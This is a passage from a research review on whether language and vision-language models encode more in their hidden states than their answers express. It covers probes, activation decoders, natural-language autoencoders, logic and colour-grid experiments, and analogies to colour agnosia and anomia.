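Suppose a different system places the greens closer together, with the 90-degree hue at 105 degrees and the 150-degree hue at 135. Neighbouring greens are then 0.26 apart, while the 60-degree hue is 0.77 from the nearest green, nearly three times as far. This difference is evidence of grouping, but probe accuracy would not reveal it, because green and the invented category are perfectly separable in both systems.

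With a real model, the researcher has to choose what counts as an equal difference. A standard scale based on human colour vision works for hue, but there is no such scale for arguments or factual statements. Hidden states may also cluster by text length or topic. Even a clear cluster shows only how the model arranges its states, so the researcher needs a causal test to find out whether the arrangement affects the answers.

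### Decoders that answer in words

Some researchers train a second language model, a decoder, to put hidden states into words. The decoder receives a hidden state in place of a word and then answers questions about that state in English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such decoders on a wide range of questions. They tried one on a model that had learned to play Taboo, helping the user guess a secret word such as "tree" without ever saying it, and the decoder revealed the word.

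The decoder's answer may not show what the model knows, because a decoder is far more powerful than a linear probe and can draw on its own knowledge of the world. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much of a decoder's answer comes from the hidden states.

They began with questions that earlier research had used to evaluate decoders, such as which currency a country uses. A decoder with access to the hidden states of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%. The same model also averaged 64% when given only the original text and the question. For a model from Mistral, the average was 68% with the text and 61% with the hidden states.

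The decoder might be working from the text even when it sees only hidden states. Li and colleagues trained another model to rebuild the prompt from the hidden states, then had an ordinary model answer from the rebuilt prompt. This did about as well as the decoder on most of the questions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion and says that it makes decoders hard to evaluate.

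To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with invented countries, foods and sports, and taught these facts to the target model but not to the decoder. The decoder scored zero on all six kinds of fact. In a further experiment, they taught a set of such facts to the decoder but not to the target, and the decoder answered "correctly" between 12% and 45% of the time. Guessing explains some of this, because each kind of fact had at most ten possible answers, but it probably doesn't explain the 45% for favourite foods. The decoder seems to have recognised the names from the hidden states and supplied the facts itself.

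Natural language autoencoders are a newer kind of decoder that needs no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced them at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One copy of the target model turns a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, into a short description. A second copy tries to reproduce those numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a closer match.

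Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify a state without being true of it. On the hue circle, the first copy could call 0 degrees "January", 30 degrees "February" and so on. If the second copy learned the same code, it would reproduce every hidden state perfectly from descriptions unrelated to colour. Anthropic's method discourages such codes by first training the first copy on ordinary summaries, then penalising it for drifting from that style. This keeps the descriptions in readable English but does not make them accurate.

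The accuracy of individual claims is poor. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released with the text that the target model was reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions had no support in the text or contradicted it. Yet a separate model that saw only the descriptions could answer questions about the text's topic, grammar and other properties with 79% to 86% accuracy.

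In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These names are wrong, but they show that the passage is about somebody's real name and contain some of its letters. A claim that the text does not support could also correctly describe something the model had inferred, so these figures do not directly measure how often the descriptions are wrong about the hidden states.

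The best evidence that a decoder can add something comes from Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, either a document or descriptions of four to eight of the model's own hidden states from that document. They then asked it to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of someone writing in English. The model did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 question wordings they tried.

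Text inversion is a less likely explanation here, because the model did worse with the complete text than with the descriptions. The decoder never saw the document, so the information must have passed through the hidden states. But the decoder may have done some of the interpreting, since training had changed the decoder and not the model that answered.

With more training, the descriptions sometimes became less useful for judging a book's period even as they became better at reproducing the hidden states. This fits Šekrst and Geld's objection that these are different goals.

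When Qwen3-8B reads a description and gives the right answer, it resembles RDS naming a red patch by first thinking of blood. But RDS thinks of blood himself, while a separately trained decoder has to supply Qwen3-8B's description. The experiment therefore shows that the information is decodable, but not that Qwen3-8B can use it unaided. The gap also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model from Anthropic, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both only read the text, so a decoder had less to add.

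## Language models whose hidden states beat their answers

To show that a model's hidden states contain more than its answers do, researchers have to score both on the same questions in the same way. Early studies mostly tested whether hidden states distinguish truth from falsehood. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) found a direction that separates true statements from false ones, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers to detect false statements. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) reported that a model sometimes encodes the right answer while writing a wrong one.

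Servedio (2025) objected that such studies often used artificial statements, so their results may not hold for text that a model writes itself. A probe might also detect only that the model is unsure. For example, a model could doubt that Lyon is the capital of France without knowing that Paris is.

### Ranking answers the model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, addressed this by defining knowledge as the ability to rank the possible answers to one question. They take every pair made up of a correct answer and an incorrect one, and calculate

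K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K is close to an AUC for a single question, except that ties count as failures. Its value depends on how the researcher scores the answers. An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score can also use its hidden states. On this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

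The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a product. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used another language model to grade them. For 64% of the questions, the sample did not include the dataset's own answer, so they added it.

The three external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions.

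One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. It is harder than it looks because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, the "True" score ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. But the probe gave "Volvo Buses" only a 47% chance of being correct and "Volvo" 8%, so a 50% cut-off would have rejected every answer.

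Across the three models, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score (for example, 0.7 rather than 0.5). The average gap was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1%.

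Part of the gap exists even without probes. The "True" score beat the other two external scores in every comparison, so the models were better at checking an answer than at producing one. Similarly, AA struggled to name colours but pointed correctly to those the examiner named. In both the checking and pointing tasks, someone else supplies the answer, and the model or patient recognises it without help.

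The rest of the gap is harder to interpret, because the probe was trained on labelled answers and the external scores were not. Its correct training examples matched the dataset's wording exactly, while its incorrect ones were sampled at a setting that makes the output more random. The probe may have partly learned to prefer tidy names in the dataset's format, which the answers the researchers added by hand also follow. A classifier trained only on the text of the answers would show how much this matters, but the main results do not include one.

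The probe was also less useful than its K suggests. The models' most likely answers were right on 21.2% of questions on average. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, while picking a correct answer whenever the samples included one would have raised it to 44.3%. So on about a fifth of the questions, the samples included a correct answer but the probe scored a wrong one higher.

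### Eight kinds of request

The gap looks larger in Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), *Structured but Silent*. They sorted user requests into eight classes using three yes-or-no questions about what a model would need to carry out each request. They trained probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B just before it began its answer, then compared the probes' classifications of 920 new requests with the model's own. The model's prompt defined the classes and included four worked examples.

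| Question about the request | Probe correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Does it need outside information? | 97.3% | 78.8% |
| Does it need calculation, comparison or similar processing? | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| Does it change anything, such as making a booking? | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| All three | 94.02% | 68.04% |

Three other models of similar size showed the same pattern, with gaps of 25 to 38 percentage points.

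The comparison favours the probes, which learned from 1,600 labelled requests while the model saw four. Choo and colleagues also trained classifiers on the text of the same 1,600 requests. The best of these, which counted words and short strings of letters, got all three questions right 86% of the time. Training on the labels can therefore account for about 18 of the 26 points without using Llama's hidden states. The remaining eight points are better evidence that the hidden states contain information that this classifier didn't get from the text.

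The researchers also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One states how many cables are listed in a report called "Current Stock", then asks for that number. The title suggests that the model needs to look up live stock levels, but the request already contains the answer. The probes' accuracy fell to 60% on this set, while the text classifiers were right 36% to 39% of the time. Llama's hidden states therefore reflect more of a request's meaning than those classifiers could get from its wording.

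That does not show that Llama sorts requests into these eight classes. A probe can learn a boundary that the researcher invented, as one did with the made-up colour category on the hue circle. Llama did nearly as well as the probe at judging whether a request changes anything, where the prompt gave a clear rule based on the verb. It did much worse at judging whether a request needs outside information, which partly depends on what a model already knows. A probe trained on 1,600 examples has a much better chance of learning where the researchers drew that line.

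A fairer comparison would train the model on the same 1,600 requests to give the labels, or at least adjust the cut-offs on its own scores. Choo and colleagues accept that other prompts or further training might let the models express the labels. They did not test whether the models use this information when choosing tools.

### A model that always answers YES

The experiment by Villuri and colleagues is a better test because it compares the probe with both the model's answers and its logit margin. They mainly tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small Alibaba model with 0.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They gave it 600 sets of premises, each once with a conclusion that follows and once with an altered conclusion that does not. Most alterations added or removed a negation. Others swapped two things in the sentence, so the false conclusion used the same words as the true one.

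The model answered YES all 1,200 times and so was right exactly half the time. The probe had an AUC of 0.964 on argument patterns that were not in its training data, and with a fixed cut-off it was right on 89.8% of trials.

The logit margin in favour of YES had an AUC of 0.887, so it was usually larger for valid conclusions than for altered ones. But every margin was above zero, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above it, so the model always answered YES.

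If the margins for valid and invalid conclusions follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.887 puts the curves' centres about 1.7 standard deviations apart. Moving the cut-off to halfway between them would then make the model right about 80% of the time.

Villuri and colleagues found almost exactly this. They chose a cut-off using 29 patterns of argument and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this until every pattern had been tested. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Using the median margin as the cut-off worked equally well and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

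The probe was nearly 40 points more accurate than the model's answers, but moving the cut-off recovers 31 of those points without using hidden states. Even the remaining nine may not all be hidden knowledge, because the researchers fitted the probe's weights to this task and left the model's unchanged.

The probe also detected cues other than logic. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe could still tell valid conclusions from altered ones with an AUC of 0.817, presumably because many altered conclusions sound odd. The premises mattered much more when the alteration kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things. There, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

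### What worked examples change

A prompt with four worked examples raised the model's accuracy to 81.9%. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, but the AUC of the margins rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. This suggests that the examples mostly had the same effect as moving the cut-off, rather than teaching the model how to judge an argument.

Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any cut-off on the original margins could achieve. Writing probably let the model work further on the problem, so the improvement is not evidence that the model had the answer from the start.

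The cut-off problem occurred with more than one prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested five models, varying the phrasing, the answer labels and the order of the options. In the 90 combinations where the labels had a natural meaning, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). Beyond about two standard deviations, accuracy was close to 50% however well the margin ranked the conclusions.

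Arbitrary labels caused a different failure. When a 4-billion-parameter model had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The margin separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed. Reversing every answer would fix this, but changing the cut-off would not.

### Three explanations for an uninformative answer

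When a model's answers are no better than guessing, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations by measuring the AUC of the margin and of a probe.

| Explanation | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What should repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration: the margin ranks cases well, but the cut-off is in the wrong place | High | High | A new cut-off, or a prompt that has the same effect |
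| Misalignment: the information is in the hidden states, but the margin misses it | About 0.5 | High | Only something that uses the hidden states |
| Absence: a linear probe finds little more than the margin shows | Low | Low | Nothing, since there is no answer to recover |

Qwen3-0.6B's trouble with logic is mainly miscalibration, with a small amount of misalignment.

A method that always found hidden knowledge would be uninformative, so the researchers also built a task on which it should fail. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up. The model has to classify a proposed final position as correct or incorrect. Each wrong position was the true end of some other route, so the position alone does not reveal whether it is correct. A probe that saw only the proposed position scored 0.500, which is chance level.

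Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On routes of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, which suggests that the knowledge was absent. On routes of two or three moves, the margin's AUC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704. This is the clearest sign of misalignment in the experiments, because the probe detected information that was largely missing from the margin. But the probe's signal was still weak, since an AUC of 0.704 would allow only about 65% accuracy under the bell-curve assumption.

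### Bias, disconnection and missing categories

These explanations resemble three accounts of why a patient fails a test. Miscalibration is like response bias, misalignment is like disconnection, and absence is like never having formed the representation. The comparison is useful, but it is less reliable for misalignment than for miscalibration, and least reliable for absence.

RDS was biased against accepting colour names, but even with a better cut-off he would have scored well below the controls. For Qwen3-0.6B, the cut-off explains most of the gap. Similarly one-sided answers can therefore come from very different degrees of underlying impairment.

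Clinicians can avoid response bias by asking the patient to choose between two items, as in RDS's test with two discs. A similar test for a model would show it a valid and an invalid conclusion and ask which one follows. Forcing it to answer YES or NO about one conclusion at a time doesn't remove the bias, because it can favour YES every time. The margin's AUC suggests that the model has enough information to choose correctly between the two fairly well, though it might not be able to make the comparison.

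Misalignment resembles the disconnection that Geschwind proposed for colour anomia because changing the threshold for answering YES would help with neither. But no connection in the model has been cut, and the weights that produce its margin may just be poorly suited to this task. The probe for Qwen3-0.6B also read an earlier layer, so some of the information may have become harder to read by the final layer.

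A patient's disconnection also persists when the examiner rewords the question. RDS had trouble with colour names in several tasks over several years, although he did much better when he could answer from his memory of an object. By contrast, a model's average margin can move by several standard deviations when the prompt changes.

MAH's case shows why misalignment is not enough to establish disconnection. A probe for green would probably succeed on signals from his visual system, as it did on the hue circle, while his answers about green would be uninformative. The rules in the table would therefore classify his problem as misalignment, but it is more likely that he never formed the category. The three-way test can show whether a researcher could compute the answer from the hidden states, but not whether the system has already computed it.

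A linear probe can miss information that a later layer can use, so a probe's failure does not prove that the information is absent. In the maze case, however, the margin was also close to chance, so the information is most plausibly absent.

Qwen3-0.6B's history is more like MAH's than RDS's, because the model had not lost an ability to answer correctly. Its average margin on a version of the logic task was already 2.6 standard deviations above zero before any training in following instructions. The 4-billion-parameter version did not have this problem at the same stage. The small model's failure still looks most like the bias in RDS's answers.

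### When a model writes its own answer

A gap between hidden states and answers is much harder to establish when the model writes freely, because a probe can pick up on the quality of the writing. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusions themselves, then compared probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete. When they marked answers by looking for keywords, the classifier had an AUC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. When two stronger language models marked the answers more carefully, the classifier beat the probe by 12 to 13 points on the 4-billion-parameter model.

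The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so anyone reading the text could see that something was wrong. The hidden states may still have contained more information than the text did, but this experiment could not show it.

Studies comparing hidden states with other sources of information have found gains of very different sizes. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to signals from the model's output raised the AUC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the gains were at most 0.004, because the output signals already gave nearly perfect predictions.

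*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that, compared with features of the prompt, hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about three percentage points. The paper explains why we might expect this. The model decides whether to refuse a question, so something inside it must reflect that decision. But whether its answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent whether it is correct.

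The best result for hidden states comes from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studied models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. A probe of the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of responses that had not yet stated an answer predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.758. The token probabilities gave 0.515, and a simple classifier given the prompt and those 48 tokens reached 0.641.

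The probe therefore seems to have detected something that was not obvious from the text. However, only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, and a fine-tuned language model read the text better than the simple classifier did. Predicting that an answer will be wrong is also easier than knowing the right one. For example, a teacher who sees a pupil hesitate may expect a mistake without working out the sum.

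### Does the gap shrink in larger models?

In the logic experiment, it almost disappears.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, YES or NO only | Margin AUC | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4B | 93.2% | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8B | 84.8% | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The largest model's free answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. A probe was correct on 63% of the 82 trials that the 4B model answered wrongly, so that model may still hold some information that its answers don't show.

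Evidence from factual questions is more mixed. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 2 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their training text is public, so the researchers could check which facts it contained. For rare facts, they report 84% separability in the hidden states but 54% success in the answers, with a gap that narrows in larger models. Separability and success are different measures, so the 30-point difference does not show how many facts the models know but fail to express.

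*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) found that the gap between probe scores and answer scores shrank with model size in all five families it compared across sizes, but did not close in any. In the Llama 3 family, the probe's best score rose from 0.79 in the smallest model to 0.88 in the largest, which has 8 billion parameters, while the score for correct answers rose from 0.09 to only 0.25.

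Spelling shows why a gap of any size can be hard to interpret. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions such as the last letter of "cat". A probe could often find the letter even when the word appeared in a sentence unrelated to its spelling. About 70% of that signal was already in the list of numbers the model starts with when it processes the word. A probe that finds a "t" may therefore be reading a fact stored with the word, and the model may have done nothing to answer the question.

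Asking the question added a second signal in the later layers, and this signal grew with model size. In the largest models, the last letter was easier to read from the position where the answer should begin than from the word itself. However, Acharya and colleagues found no reliable trend in the gap between probes and answers after accounting for probes already near their maximum score.

Probes do not always work better on larger models either. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) used them to separate questions a model could answer from those it could not, before the model wrote anything. The AUC was 0.953 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.923 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.890 for Gemma 4 31B. The smallest model came from a different family, so the decline may not be due to size alone.

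*Revealing economic facts* (2025) tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, the largest with a reported gap, including one that reasons at length before answering. A linear model fitted to the hidden states often estimated economic statistics better than the model's written answer, especially for less common statistics. It needed only a few dozen labelled examples. Fitting to those examples can correct a consistent tendency to guess too high or too low, much as a new cut-off corrects a tendency to say YES. But this correction is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the researchers could also beat the written answers for a statistic without any labelled examples of that statistic.

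The size of the gap can also depend heavily on how researchers let the model answer. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 labelled questions to find a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. Choosing answers by this direction raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B on a multiple-choice science test from 48% to 80%. The 48% was based on the probability the model gave to the text of each answer separately, so the options never appeared together in a prompt.

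The direction gave no advantage when Armstrong and colleagues had a model write its own answers to general-knowledge questions. The model produced five answers to each question. Using the direction to choose one gave a correct answer 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% when the model picked the most likely token at each step. Choosing a correct answer whenever the five included one would have scored 46.7%. The researchers attribute the result to the format, because the direction came from short answers and the model often wrote longer ones.

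## Vision-language models that encode colour grids they cannot transcribe

Vision-language models answer written questions about images. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed such models grids of coloured squares and asked them to write the colours as numbers. Some models failed on surprisingly small grids, although a probe could recover nearly every colour from an early stage of processing. The researchers call this gap "Digital Agnosia", after disorders in which people can see but cannot recognise what they see.

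### From image to numbers

A typical vision-language model has three parts. The vision encoder divides the image into small squares called patches and computes a list of numbers for each one. A projection layer converts these lists into the language model's input format. The language model processes the converted lists together with the question and writes the answer.

Qwen3-VL-8B, an Alibaba model, divides a 512 × 512 pixel image into 1,024 patches. It then merges each block of four patches, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens. The probe reads the encoder's output just before this merger.

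The prompt includes a key, such as 0 for white, 1 for red and 2 for blue. If the top row of a grid is white, red, red, the first row of the answer should be [0, 1, 1]. The colours are random, so the model can't work them out from general knowledge. With three colours, guessing gets about 33% of the squares right.

| Grid | Qwen3-VL-8B, answers | InternVL3.5-8B, answers | Qwen3-VL-8B, probe | InternVL3.5-8B, probe |
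|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 96.6% | 100% | | |
| 6 × 6 | 71.2% | 98.1% | | |
| 9 × 9 | 40.0% | 64.8% | | |
| 12 × 12 | 35.0% | 35.6% | | |
| 20 × 20 | | | 99.9% | 100% |
| 32 × 32 | | | 100% | 100% |
| 48 × 48 | | | 72.3% | 98.8% |
| 64 × 64 | | | 54.8% | 69.3% |

Both models were close to guessing at 12 × 12, while both probes were perfect on grids with seven times as many squares.

Zhang and colleagues also report how often a model got a whole grid right, but some of these figures for Qwen must be wrong. At 4 × 4 the figure is zero, so every grid would have had at least one error among its 16 squares, and Qwen could have got at most 93.75% of the squares right, not 96.6%.

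The proprietary models coped with larger grids before they failed.

| Size of grid | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 9 × 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 65.6% |
| 12 × 12 | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 41.5% |
| 20 × 20 | 84.3% | 64.4% | 87.8% | 33.7% |
| 32 × 32 | 35.0% | 34.1% | 38.5% | 0% |

GPT-5-mini's score of zero is well below guessing, so it can't measure colour recognition. The researchers gave an answer zero if their software could not read it as a matrix. They also capped answers at 2,048 tokens, which may have cut some short, since a 32 × 32 matrix contains 1,024 numbers and almost as many commas.

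### Bigger models and better encoders

Qwen3-VL-32B got 62.4% of the squares right on 12 × 12 grids, compared with 35.0% for the 8B model. Both use the same encoder design, so the improvement probably comes from the larger language model. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that colour naming in four InternVL models of different sizes depended on the language model, even though all four shared one encoder design.

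A better encoder did not have the same effect. InternVL3.5-38B's encoder is about 20 times the size of the 14B model's. The larger encoder raised the probe's score at 64 × 64 from 69.3% to 73.3%, but the model's own score at 12 × 12 fell from 46.2% to 39.6%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared each encoder before and after developers trained it together with a language model. They call this training "alignment", meaning that the two parts learn to work together, not that the model learns human values. The training raised the probe's score on Qwen's encoder from 75.4% to 100% for 32 × 32 grids, but the accuracy of the model's answers had already collapsed on much smaller grids.

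The 75.4% score before joint training shows that an encoder can lose some of the information about the grid, so a perfect probe score is not automatic. This helps answer the objection that a classifier working from the raw pixels would also be perfect, since at 32 × 32 each patch contains exactly one square.

### Losing the place

Both 8B models transcribed 2 × 2 grids perfectly, and InternVL also transcribed 4 × 4 grids perfectly, so the models can identify the colours and match them to the right numbers. MAH, by contrast, cannot name even a primary colour, and RDS named about a third of the chromatic patches he was shown one at a time. On that evidence, the models have neither colour agnosia nor colour anomia.

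The models' errors suggest that they instead lose track of which square comes next. In both 8B models, accuracy generally falls from left to right and from top to bottom, the order in which they write the numbers, and rises slightly in the last rows. On 12 × 12 grids, GPT-5-mini's accuracy is high only near the top left corner. Gemini 3 Flash is an exception, since it has the most trouble with the top and bottom rows of 20 × 20 grids.

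When the researchers used ten colours instead of three, Qwen's score at 6 × 6 rose from 69.6% to 82.2%, or from about 54% to 80% after correcting for guessing. A larger palette should have made the task harder if the models had trouble telling colours apart or naming them. The probe's score at 48 × 48 fell from 72.3% to 54.4% with the larger palette. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied colours serve as landmarks, whereas long runs of the same few numbers make it easier for a model to make mistakes.

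A person reading out 144 coloured squares without a finger on the page might also lose their place, and that would not be agnosia. The closest clinical comparison is probably simultanagnosia, in which a person can recognise single objects but cannot take in several at once. This comparison is loose, because the models may process all the squares and go wrong only while writing. The researchers could test this by drawing a border around one square and asking for its colour. If a model named that colour correctly in a grid it could not transcribe, it would have trouble keeping its place but not identifying colours.

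### What the probe doesn't have to do

The probe had a much easier task than the model. The researchers trained the probe on 8,000 labelled grids (over eight million squares at 32 × 32), while the model answered without training on the task or reasoning in writing first. Part of the gap between the probe and the model may therefore come from the labels, as in the text-only experiments.

The probe also doesn't have to locate the squares, because the researchers resized the encoder's output to match the grid. This gave each square its own list of numbers, and the probe classified each list separately. This is like an examiner pointing to each square in turn and asking for its colour. The probe's score therefore shows that the colours can be decoded at known positions, but not that the model could have kept its place in the grid.

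Information might also be lost after the point where the probe reads it. Merging patches probably doesn't cause this at 12 × 12, because each square is about 43 pixels wide and a merged token is only 32 pixels across. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports that probes on two other small models recovered most of the necessary information both before and after the projection layer. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2025), Fu, Bonnen and colleagues tested six visual tasks on which models often scored near chance, but probes at every layer remained about as accurate as the vision encoder.

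Results for charts were less uniform. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could recover the position of every point from the encoders of three models, but were less accurate inside the language models. The language models may still have contained the information in a form that the probes could not read.

Some studies compare scores that measure different things. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), probes distinguished altered images from the originals with 72% to 79% accuracy, while the models changed their answers for only 2% to 11% of the images. The paper subtracts the second figure from the first and gets a gap of 66 to 71 points. But guessing gives 50% accuracy on the probe's task, so even an uninformative probe would have produced a gap of about 40 points.

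### Colours of real objects

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of the right answer after the projection layer. They asked two models about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. In one example, one model answers "green" for a red traffic light.

Their probe measures how strongly the model's states for that part of the image favour the right word over its competitors, such as "red" over other colour words. They found evidence for both the object and the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

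Since the probe can be wrong, the researchers also calculated lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. To get these, they added noise to the object in each picture and counted how often the probe then detected no evidence. They assumed that it would detect none at least as often when the evidence was truly missing.

For LLaVA, the probe found no evidence in 15.6% of the errors and, based on the published minimum, in about 69.3% of the noisy versions. Under the paper's assumption, the evidence was missing in at most 15.6/69.3, or 22.5%, of the errors.

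This assumption could fail if the probe detects what an object is rather than its visible colour. It might find "yellow" in the states for a banana because bananas are usually yellow. The estimate also counts the evidence as present whenever the probe accepts the right colour, even if it would also accept the wrong one.

A further experiment partly supports the diagnosis. Increasing the language model's attention to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. However, about three-quarters of the errors with evidence remained, and because the method directs the model to the right location, it could also help a model that had lost track of its position in the image.

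Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, tested knowledge of object colours, which MAH lacked and RDS largely kept. They showed three models greyscale pictures of 708 kinds of object and asked for each object's typical colour. They tested their probes on kinds of object not in the training data, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that bananas are yellow.

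| Model | Probe correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo | 42.7% | 44.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 40.6% | 25.6% |
| PaliGemma | 43.2% | 4.1% |

The probes did about equally well on all three models, so the gap varies almost entirely because of the models' answers. PaliGemma scored 4.1%, less than the 14% it would have scored by always answering "white". It could name 61.3% of the objects, so failing to recognise them doesn't fully explain the low score. A model that scores below a constant guess may be answering the question in the wrong way, for example by giving the grey it was shown. A wrongly placed cut-off had a similar effect on the small Qwen model that always answered YES.

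### A link that training never made

The nearest parallel to colour anomia comes from *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg et al., 2026). The paper studied models built by joining a vision model to a language model, each of which already represented a concept to some degree. If the paired images and text used to join them lacked that concept, the combined model failed to recognise it. As in Geschwind's account of colour anomia, information was available on both sides but the link between them was missing, although in these models it had never formed rather than being broken, as it was in his patients.

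Gideoni and colleagues argue that a projection layer that has learned to link many concepts often fails on a new one, because images and words have different patterns of similarity. A simple projection cannot match the two patterns exactly. They tested analogies such as king is to queen as man is to woman. Language models ranked the right answer among their top ten more than 75% of the time, and vision models did so less than 45% of the time.

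This is an unlikely explanation for the grid errors, because the models could already link the colours to numbers in small grids.

### Good naming and poor matching

Psychologists have also given vision-language models many of the tests that clinicians use to look for brain damage. In late 2024 they tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then among the leading models, on 51 visual tasks and compared them with healthy adults. The models slightly outperformed people at recognising objects but did much worse at judging lengths, sizes and orientations, and at matching abstract shapes.

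Clinicians usually treat a score more than two standard deviations below the healthy average as a sign of impairment. By that standard, GPT-4o and Claude were impaired on 18 of the 50 tasks that allowed this comparison, and Gemini on 16. The battery did not test hue matching, so it cannot show whether the models would pass the colour tests that MAH passed.

The models in Grid2Matrix retain basic visual information but fail to put it into words, while the models in the battery name objects well but fail at basic matching. This pattern resembles a double dissociation, but the matching tasks also required an answer in words, such as "Option 1". A model might fail because its encoder lost the shapes, because it could not compare them, or because it did not turn a correct comparison into the right answer. The psychologists could not check the encoders because all three models are closed.

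The supposedly spared ability in Grid2Matrix is also the probe's, and naming one object is a different task from transcribing a hundred squares. No model was tested on both. The two sets of results are compatible with a single weakness, in which the models can identify one clear item but have trouble keeping track of several or comparing them.

Question format may also matter, because most of the naming tasks used recognisable objects while the matching tasks often used abstract shapes. Format can't explain everything, though, because the models could name separate letters and shapes but did considerably worse when the same items overlapped.

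*VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) describes a problem closer to the reverse of anomia. Models could recognise the text in an image but not use it to answer a question. Letting them reason in writing removed the problem, because the written reasoning put the answer into words. A model that can report information may therefore still be unable to use it for something else.

### A matching test with a probe

*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) combined probes with a matching task, which *Grid2Matrix* did not include. The model saw one image with a marked shape and another with four shapes, and had to choose which of the four matched the marked one. When the shapes were meaningless squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

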